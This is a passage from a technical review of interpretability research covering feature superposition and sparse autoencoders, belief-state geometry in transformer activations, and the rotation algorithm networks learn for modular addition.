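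Researchers knew about polysemantic neurons before they had this hypothesis, so they can't count these neurons as a successful prediction. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. Scherlis and colleagues noted in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) that features can be rotated relative to the neurons. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe another cause that Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024. In small networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, and training may leave them there.

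### Earlier hints

Two older lines of work made superposition plausible. One concerned word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how people produce text, that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, with more weight on the more common senses. They recovered the senses with sparse coding, the method that Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs.

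The other was compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements. This is normally impossible, but it can work if almost all the numbers are zero. For a list of n numbers with at most k that are not zero, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k), which can be far smaller than n. However, recovering the list requires an optimisation procedure, whereas a network layer has only a multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, and this restriction increases the width needed. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that if a single linear map must read back every possible combination of k active features, the width needed grows almost with the square of k.

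### A model small enough to solve

These results showed that a network could in principle pack features this way, but not that training would lead it to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to find out. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

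h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the weight table is the direction that stores feature i, and the same table, turned on its side, reads the features back. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. When feature i alone is active, with value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

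The first term measures how badly the network reproduces the active feature. The second measures interference, the false readings that this feature causes in the others. Without the ReLU, both positive and negative overlaps between directions increase the loss, and storing more than m features never lowers it. A linear network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, a negative overlap produces a negative reading, which is set to zero and adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

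The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can store one feature and drop the other, for an average squared error of p. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. With the ReLU, it then makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out, for an average squared error of 2p². At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so sharing the dimension reduces the error tenfold. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout of the shared dimension recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, which in total is no better than recovering one feature fully and losing the other.

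The two errors are equal at p = 1/2, so the better arrangement switches abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues made a similar calculation for features of unequal importance, then trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks changed abruptly between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension, much as calculated. But the calculation compared only a few arrangements the team had thought of. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found another arrangement, in which the two features can point the same way when both are common and important.

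### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features and two dimensions, training on sparse data can arrange the features as a regular pentagon. If the feature directions have length 1, neighbours, which are 72 degrees apart, overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features two places apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The ReLU removes the negative overlap, but the positive overlap between neighbours remains a problem.

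We can find a length and a bias that remove it. Let q be the squared length of every direction and b the bias. To read a single active feature correctly and its neighbours as zero, the network needs

q + b = 1 and 0.309q + b = 0

which gives q = 1.447 and b = −0.447. One active feature of value 1 then reads exactly 1, and the other four read 0. This is exact only for the value 1. A feature of value 0.5 reads as 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. A trained network has to compromise across all the values it sees.

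The network makes larger errors when several features are active. The table shows its readings for features numbered in order around the pentagon. Each feature is either absent or has a value of 1.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
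| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are both active, the network reads each as stronger than it is. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they suppress each other completely, and the network outputs feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. When all five are active, their directions add up to zero, so h is the same as for an empty input and no decoder could tell the two apart. The arrangement works only because inputs with more than one active feature are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more.

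With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed separate groups shaped like pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at simple fractions, such as 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The team had not expected this, and only afterwards connected it with the Thomson problem, a puzzle about how charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. So the shapes were an observation-first discovery, even in the toy model. The team thought they looked "too elegant to be true" and doubted that they would carry over to real networks.

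### From the toy model to language models

The linear representation hypothesis links the toy model to real networks. The hypothesis is that a network's activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues expected this because networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. If real features are also sparse, then finding them is a sparse coding problem, and a large enough dictionary of directions should separate the activity of neurons with many meanings into features with one meaning each. In 2022 this was a prediction about language models, and the team warned that finding the features would take an enormous amount of computation.

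The tool for testing it was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations h of a larger one. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is a candidate for a feature's direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h. The penalty λ keeps most of them at zero for any given input.

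Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2023 that many latents in small language models had recognisable meanings, as did Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Bricken's team found thousands of latents in a layer of 512 neurons, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a successful intervention, because strengthening it made the model fixate on the bridge.

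The prediction had done well so far. It was made before these results, it carried over from artificial data to a commercial language model, and changing some latents changed the model's behaviour in the ways their labels implied. But a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, even if the network doesn't contain the features the theory assumes.

### Where the dictionaries fell short

Researchers soon found that latents matched single concepts less neatly than the theory had suggested. One concept could split into several narrower latents as the dictionary grew. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. Suppose one latent represents words beginning with S and another represents "snake". When the text contains "snake", the second can encode both facts, so the autoencoder lowers the penalty by leaving the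 first at zero. The latent for S then has exceptions that its label omits. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 by requiring small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the model's activations on their own, though explained variance fell by two percentage points.

Dictionaries can also differ between training runs. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations, and different random starting points gave different latents. In the same study, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents close to a single direction. Activations varied a lot along that direction, but it had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An autoencoder whose training took later layers into account had two latents close to it.

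Korznikov and colleagues produced more damaging evidence in 2026 by fixing some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or keeping its directions close to random ones, and training the rest. Shi and colleagues report that these versions scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are the network's own. Other tests do separate trained from random directions. In GPT-2, a dictionary with random directions was much worse at controlling how the model worked out which person in a sentence received something. On a model trained on chess games, dictionaries recovered much of the state of the board, scoring 0.85, compared with 0.01 for the same method on an untrained model. Simple linear probes did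 better still, at 0.98.

Dictionaries have also done poorly in practical comparisons. Wu and colleagues (2025) found them uncompetitive with simpler methods for steering models and detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes that used a sparse autoencoder's latents when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. On average, ordinary logistic regression did better in all four conditions.

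Korznikov and colleagues ran another experiment that helps show how far this counts against superposition. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on the resulting activations. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, while another design recovered 99.9% of them. The data had more features than dimensions by design, so an autoencoder can fail to find the features even when superposition is present. It can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. The prediction that dictionary methods would find features with single meanings has partly succeeded, but the stronger hope that they would return a complete and unique list has not been borne out.

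### Features that are not single directions

The linear representation hypothesis also has limits. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange days, months and years in circles, each spanning two dimensions, and that moving a model's representation along a circle can change its answers. Each circle may instead be several correlated one-dimensional features that a layer has compressed. This is still unresolved, but in either case a dictionary with one direction per feature would split the circle into several features.

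Word order raises a different problem. If a model represented a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same sum. It could have a separate feature for every word in every position, but it would need a vast number of them. McCoy and colleagues tested an older proposal from cognitive science. It gives each word a vector f and each grammatical role a vector r, combines them by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, and adds up the results:

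representation = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

They found this formula closely approximated representations in seven language models. When they edited one model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for some combinations of word and role that they had not used to fit it. Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed the formula in 1990 as a way to build networks, so this is a fairly strong example of theory coming before the finding, and it concerns structure that a plain list of features leaves out.

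### Wider networks and lower loss

The theory also has consequences for how much a network improves when it becomes wider. However we arrange n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two different directions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the least possible overlap. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that, when a network stores nearly all its features in superposition, its loss should fall in the same proportion. But if a few features are much more common than the rest, the loss should follow a different power of the width, which depends on how quickly feature frequencies drop.

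The three researchers treated each token as a feature and found that token frequencies fell within the range where the simple rule should apply. In openly available language models, the loss was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. The theory predicts an exponent of 1, which is close for such a simplified theory but outside the stated error. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers measured overlap only in the last step of each model, which selects among tokens, so overlap might not determine the loss in the rest of the network. A direct test would change the amount of interference while keeping the width fixed.

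Superposition might also explain adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker could activate many overlapping directions at once so that their interference adds up. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. When Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave small classifiers as many dimensions as classes, the directions moved to right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The evidence is mixed in larger networks, where the estimated number of features falls as a network becomes more robust under some estimation methods but not others.

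In 2022, Elhage and colleagues also expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition. These models switch on only some of their neurons for each token, so giving a feature its own neuron would take less compute. Such models are now common, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested the prediction directly.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network must combine features as well as store them, for example to detect that a text is both French and about law. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features and found neurons that each processed several features. Hänni and colleagues (2024) studied how much computation of this kind is possible in theory. They connected each neuron to a random set of yes-or-no features and gave it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two of its features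 are active. They could then detect whether two particular features were both present by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other active features cause false alarms, but these mostly average out if few features are active at a time.

With this design, the number of neurons needed for every pair of n features grows only as the eighth power of log n, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error. But with a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for networks of realistic size. It also doesn't imply that training would find such a design. A successful probe wouldn't be enough to show that training had found it, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random networks already make all the pairs readable.

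The best-known attempt to find a trained example went wrong at first. Braun and colleagues (2025) gave a network 50 neurons and asked it to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that each neuron was doing more than one feature's work. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues showed that the experiment's fixed random encoding had changed the task. The network was really learning

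y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M mixes a little of each feature into the others. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. They ran each test only once and did not fully work out what the network was doing, but it was no longer good evidence for computation in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then used the task without the mixing and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it handled them all. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons belonging to another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. The outputs were somewhat too small, with an average slope of 0.81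 instead of 1. This is convincing evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, but training with the usual loss didn't produce such computation in this task.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. The deeper circuits designed by Hänni and colleagues need such correction to keep small errors from building up from layer to layer. Overlap between features also makes real circuits harder to trace. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider the weights it produces a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

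### The general claim and the geometry

The general claim that networks store features in overlapping directions has held up well. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for it in the early layers of a family of language models, where individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one such compound, adding up the activations of three neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other word combinations, as expected if the feature were a direction shared among those neurons. But the researchers did not try to establish that there were more features than neurons. Dictionaries with millions of latents don't establish this either, since many of the latents may be near-duplicates.

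The regular shapes have held up much less well. Even in toy models, they depend on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues note that the model studied by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a quadratic function, tends to produce one large group of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model produces several small polygons and polyhedra. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must form orderly groups when they use up all the available capacity, which helps to explain the shapes seen in 2022. But the proof came after the observation and concerns the same kind of toy model.

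As of 2026, researchers have not found the same pattern in language models. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have instead found circles and clusters of related features, not regular polytopes, the family of shapes that includes pentagons and tetrahedra. They trace the difference to the assumption that features occur independently. In real text, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. If their directions overlap, the interference is useful because the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other.

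To test this, they trained the 2022 toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, words of similar kinds formed clear clusters, which weakened as the number of dimensions rose to 800. The clusters reappeared when the team added weight decay, which penalises the total squared length of the model's directions. That total is about 10,000 if the model stores each word separately and filters out the interference, but only 200 if it stores just the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence.

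Elhage and colleagues had seen part of this in their own experiments with correlated features. Those features tended to lie at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and merged when there was less still. The team also said in 2022 that superposition was likely to generalise but that the geometry was much less certain, and this forecast has proved more accurate than the prediction of pentagons.

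## Can the theory of optimal prediction give the shape of a transformer's activations?

The superposition hypothesis describes how a network stores features, but not which features it needs. Computational mechanics offers an answer. This branch of mathematics grew out of attempts to find the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it specifies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Language models learn to predict the next token, so we might be able to use the same mathematics to work out what their activations should contain and how they should be arranged.

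### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model describes a source of tokens that is always in one of several states. At each step the source moves at random to another state, or stays where it is, and prints a token. The probabilities of each move and token depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but never the states.

Take a source with two states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1, and then prints a token. State A prints "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. Before seeing any tokens, an observer gives each state a probability of 0.5. If the first token is "a", the observer multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 for state A and by 0.2 for state B, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and rescales these to add up to 1. The probability of state A is now 0.8.

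Suppose the next token is "b". The source may have switched states before producing it, so the probability of A before looking at the token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Multiplying by the probability of "b" in each state gives 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 for A and 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208 for B, or 0.42 and 0.58 after rescaling to sum to 1. If the tokens had arrived in the opposite order, the two probabilities would be swapped, even though the token counts would be the same.

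These probabilities are the observer's belief state. In general, let η be the current belief, written as a row of numbers, and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and prints x. The new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the probability that the observer had given to the token x.

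### From a triangle to a fractal

A belief about two states is a point on a line between certainty of A and certainty of B, and a belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a three-state source called Mess3. In their version, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state prints its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

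When the observer sees the first state's letter, the update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one near the first corner, in which the first state has a probability of at least 0.37. The other two letters do the same at the other corners. The three smaller triangles overlap near the middles of the sides but leave a hole in the centre. The next letter squeezes this figure, including its hole, towards a corner, so smaller holes appear near the corners too. After many letters, the beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern whose parts are distorted copies of the whole.

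Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield described Mess3 in 2017, and the update rule is much older, so nobody could have adjusted this fractal to fit a transformer trained later. The fractal is also too intricate for a network to match by accident.

### What the theory proves

The argument for expecting the fractal inside a network begins with the fact that an optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for the future, even when they imply the same next token, because the difference may affect a later one. Belief states calculated for the smallest model of the source keep these distinctions. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the underlying results in 2001.

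These results apply directly to a recurrent network, which carries all its information about the past forward in a single state. If such a network predicts as well as possible, that state must contain the information in the belief. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so no single activation has to summarise them all. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and hypothesised that the information is present at each position, possibly spread over several layers.

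They also needed the activations to preserve the shape of the beliefs. They guessed that a linear map, which can stretch, rotate and flatten but cannot bend, would recover the belief from the activation. Optimal prediction does not require this. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves one of the paper's two tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Much of the prediction therefore comes from the guess, because the activations could hold the same information in a form that looks nothing like the fractal.

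### The first experiments

The transformers had four layers, with one attention head in each, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. They read at most ten tokens at a time and learned only to predict the next one. For every possible input, the team calculated the correct belief b, recorded the activation a, and used linear regression to find the W and c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. For Mess3, the final layer contained a flat, two-dimensional picture that closely matched the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The picture was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

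A regression with 64 input variables might produce a fractal just because it was fitted to one. To check for this, the team fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where the error was similar. When they also shuffled the beliefs, pairing each activation with the belief for some other input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

However, the fractal is less surprising than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 each belief corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and a linear map converts one into the other. A linear probe therefore cannot distinguish which of the two a network represents. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must have those probabilities available near its output, though it could represent them in a nonlinear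 form, such as their logarithms.

The other source provides a better test because different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows that a new group is about to start and one who knows that the first bit of a group has just appeared both expect 0 or 1 with equal probability, but their predictions for later bits differ. This source has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. The network kept distinctions between beliefs that it did not need for predicting the next token. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%.

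But this geometry appeared only when the team joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. Its absence from the final layer alone fits the hypothesis, since that layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. Joining the layers, though, gives the regression several times as many numbers to work with and makes the prediction less specific about where the geometry should be. The team did not intervene on either network, and said they had not tested whether the networks used the beliefs or performed the updates.

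### How attention changes the prediction

The exact update works through the tokens in order, and the effect of each token depends on the belief that the earlier ones produced. An attention layer handles all positions at once. It can weight the earlier tokens and add up their contributions, but it cannot feed the result for one position into the calculation for the next. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. Each token supplies a separate correction to the belief that the observer would hold with no evidence:

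constrained belief = Pr(state now) + Σₛ [Pr(state now | token at s) − Pr(state now)]

For the two-state source, an "a" that has just appeared adds 0.3 to the starting probability of 0.5. This contribution shrinks by a fifth with every step because the source may have switched, so one step later the "a" adds 0.24.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in state A | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.80 |
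| a, b | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| a, a | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| a, a, b | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The constrained belief can exceed 1, so it isn't always a probability. In single-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention formed a fractal close to the one their formula gives. The MLP then transformed it into a different fractal, that of the exact beliefs.

The formula also has consequences for the weights. If Mess3 moves to each of its other states with probability x, a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, so at x = 0.15 attention should fall by 45% with each step back, whatever the tokens are. The vectors that attention adds for the same letter should be parallel, and longer where the attention weight is smaller. The trained networks matched these predictions closely.

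When x is greater than 1/3, the factor becomes negative. At x = 0.5, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in one state a moment ago is evidence that it has now left. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't reproduce the alternating signs, but two heads adding opposite vectors can. In the experiments, networks with one head had a distorted geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

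The team had already seen the unexpected fractal and the decaying attention when they adopted the assumption behind their formula, so those two results were not predicted in advance. The relations between attention weights and vector lengths, and the need for another head, are stronger evidence because they follow from the assumption and could have turned out false. The formula gave the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions, for reasons the team did not understand, and the match weakened when the tokens carried much more or much less information about the state. The formula also doesn't predict how the MLP carries out its part of the computation.

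### Recurrent networks and sources with parts

If belief geometry comes from the task, it should also appear in other kinds of network. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports it in both recurrent networks and transformers, while networks with random weights fitted badly. The paper also tests sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce. One of these can be described compactly with a single quantum bit, and its beliefs fill part of a disc instead of a triangle. The network needs only ordinary vectors to represent points on the disc, so nothing quantum happens inside it. The activations matched this compact description better than they matched a finite hidden Markov model approximating the source.

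The number of dimensions is a harder problem. If a source consists of five independent parts with three dimensions each, a network needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to represent beliefs about every combination, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each part separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such a source, giving each combination of outputs its own token so that the tokens themselves did not reveal the parts. Eleven dimensions were enough to account for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a network tracking every combination would have needed 135 to reach the same 95%. The directions representing different parts were also nearly at right angles to each other.

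The team then replaced a fifth of the tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the parts depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. The network still settled on roughly the same small number of dimensions. With more noise, its activations compressed into fewer dimensions early in training and expanded into more later. Recurrent networks behaved similarly, although the limit on dimensions was less sharp in wider ones. In this study, each part's belief again corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so the results concern how the network arranges information and don't show that it represents anything beyond the next token.

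Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to two sources that respond to each other's outputs, this time with interventions. A transformer represented a separate belief about each source, and linear maps recovered both almost perfectly. When the team replaced one belief with the corresponding belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new pair of beliefs. This kind of steering failed for some other pairs of sources. They also found that merging tokens, which gives the observer less detail, can destroy the separation between beliefs.

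### Language models reading artificial data

Balcells and colleagues tested six openly available language models that had not been trained on these sources. They gave each language model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, and it had to infer the source from the prompt alone. Across 40 sources, a linear map from the best layer's activations explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the beliefs.

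Those figures overstate the result. For most of the sources, the team could also recover much of the supposed belief when the letters were independent and there was no hidden state to track. The real sequences usually gave a better fit, and the difference was largest where the theory predicted it would be. The team also chose sources that the models could predict nearly optimally, and the smallest model did poorly on many of them.

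In the interventions, the team replaced or shifted the belief at the last ten positions. In later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting an unrelated belief did not. But a belief includes the next-token probabilities, which alone could have produced the effect. The team also shifted beliefs in a direction that leaves those probabilities unchanged. This change was detectable in later layers, but it is unclear whether predictions further ahead were affected.

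Other work suggests caution about both the interventions and the linear map. In a language model trained to imitate a Bayesian recommender, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found layers where a probe could still read a belief but changing that belief no longer steered the recommendation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model's beliefs about an average and a spread lie on curved surfaces, and that interventions following the curve work better than straight ones. The map could still be linear, because a family of probability distributions can itself be curved, but moving the activations in a straight line can then produce a belief outside the intended family.

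Nearly all the experiments on sources with known hidden states come from Simplex, the research organisation of Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, or from people who have worked with them. The results agree with each other, but few come from groups with no stake in the theory.

### Natural text

For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so nobody can write down T(x), calculate the beliefs or draw the shape to look for. Shai and colleagues replied in 2024 that any collection of token sequences can be described by a hidden Markov model if we allow infinitely many states. The framework therefore covers any text, but it doesn't predict a particular shape. They accepted that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it, and the theory did not predict what the model would discard. Keeping separate beliefs about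 separate parts of the hidden process would save many dimensions, but for text someone would still have to identify the parts. Board games are easier because the position on the board determines what can follow. Researchers have found board states in models trained on Othello moves.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, on ordinary web text. It grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by direction and kept 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill such a shape. In an earlier test on artificial data with five known parts, the method found all five, but it explained only 61% of the variance on average.

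Several unrelated latents can also fill out a triangle, so Levinson checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. None of three random groups passed according to the paper's table, although its caption says one did. Only one of the five also responded well to steering (it scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group). Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was hard to recognise, and the group failed the prediction test in the interior, where a true mixture of beliefs should help most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

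This search used the theory to decide what kind of shape to look for, but a language model labelled the corners only after the search had found the shapes, so the work was closer to observation-first discovery. A theory-first test would need text whose hidden states researchers control. For example, they could generate documents by switching between three small language models with fixed probabilities. At every token, they could then calculate the exact probability, given the text so far, that each model was writing. This would tell them which triangle to look for before they examined a larger model that reads the documents.

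## Can mathematics derive the algorithm a network learns for arithmetic?

The theory of belief states describes what a network should represent, but not the steps it takes to compute an answer. Arithmetic is a good test of whether theory can predict those steps, because mathematicians understand it thoroughly and researchers can run a small network on every possible question. Most of the work concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

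In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly. One member of the team, Tom Lieberum, noticed periodic patterns inside the network, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from its weights.

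### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers on a circle. With modulus p and frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and adds two angles, α and β, by using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. The table shows these scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

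| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum of k = 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Sum of all three | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

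Each frequency alone gives the correct answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. The next-highest answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from all three widens the gap to 3.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency leaves a gap of only about 0.0015, so the extra frequencies are much more useful.

The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The result satisfies the intervention test, but researchers found the algorithm by observing the network rather than by deriving it from theory.

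### Derivations after the discovery

Also in 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down weights for a simpler network that can solve the task. Its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron adds u(a) and v(b), squares the sum, and multiplies the result by w(c) to give its contribution to the score of answer c. With ω for 2πk/p, suitable weights are

u(a) = cos(ωa + θ), v(b) = cos(ωb + φ), w(c) = cos(ωc + θ + φ)

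Squaring the sum produces the product 2u(a)v(b). Multiplying that by w(c) gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), the score we want, plus terms that depend on the offsets θ and φ. If many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread offsets, the unwanted terms cancel. So a network can add this way, but we can't tell from the construction alone whether training would produce it.

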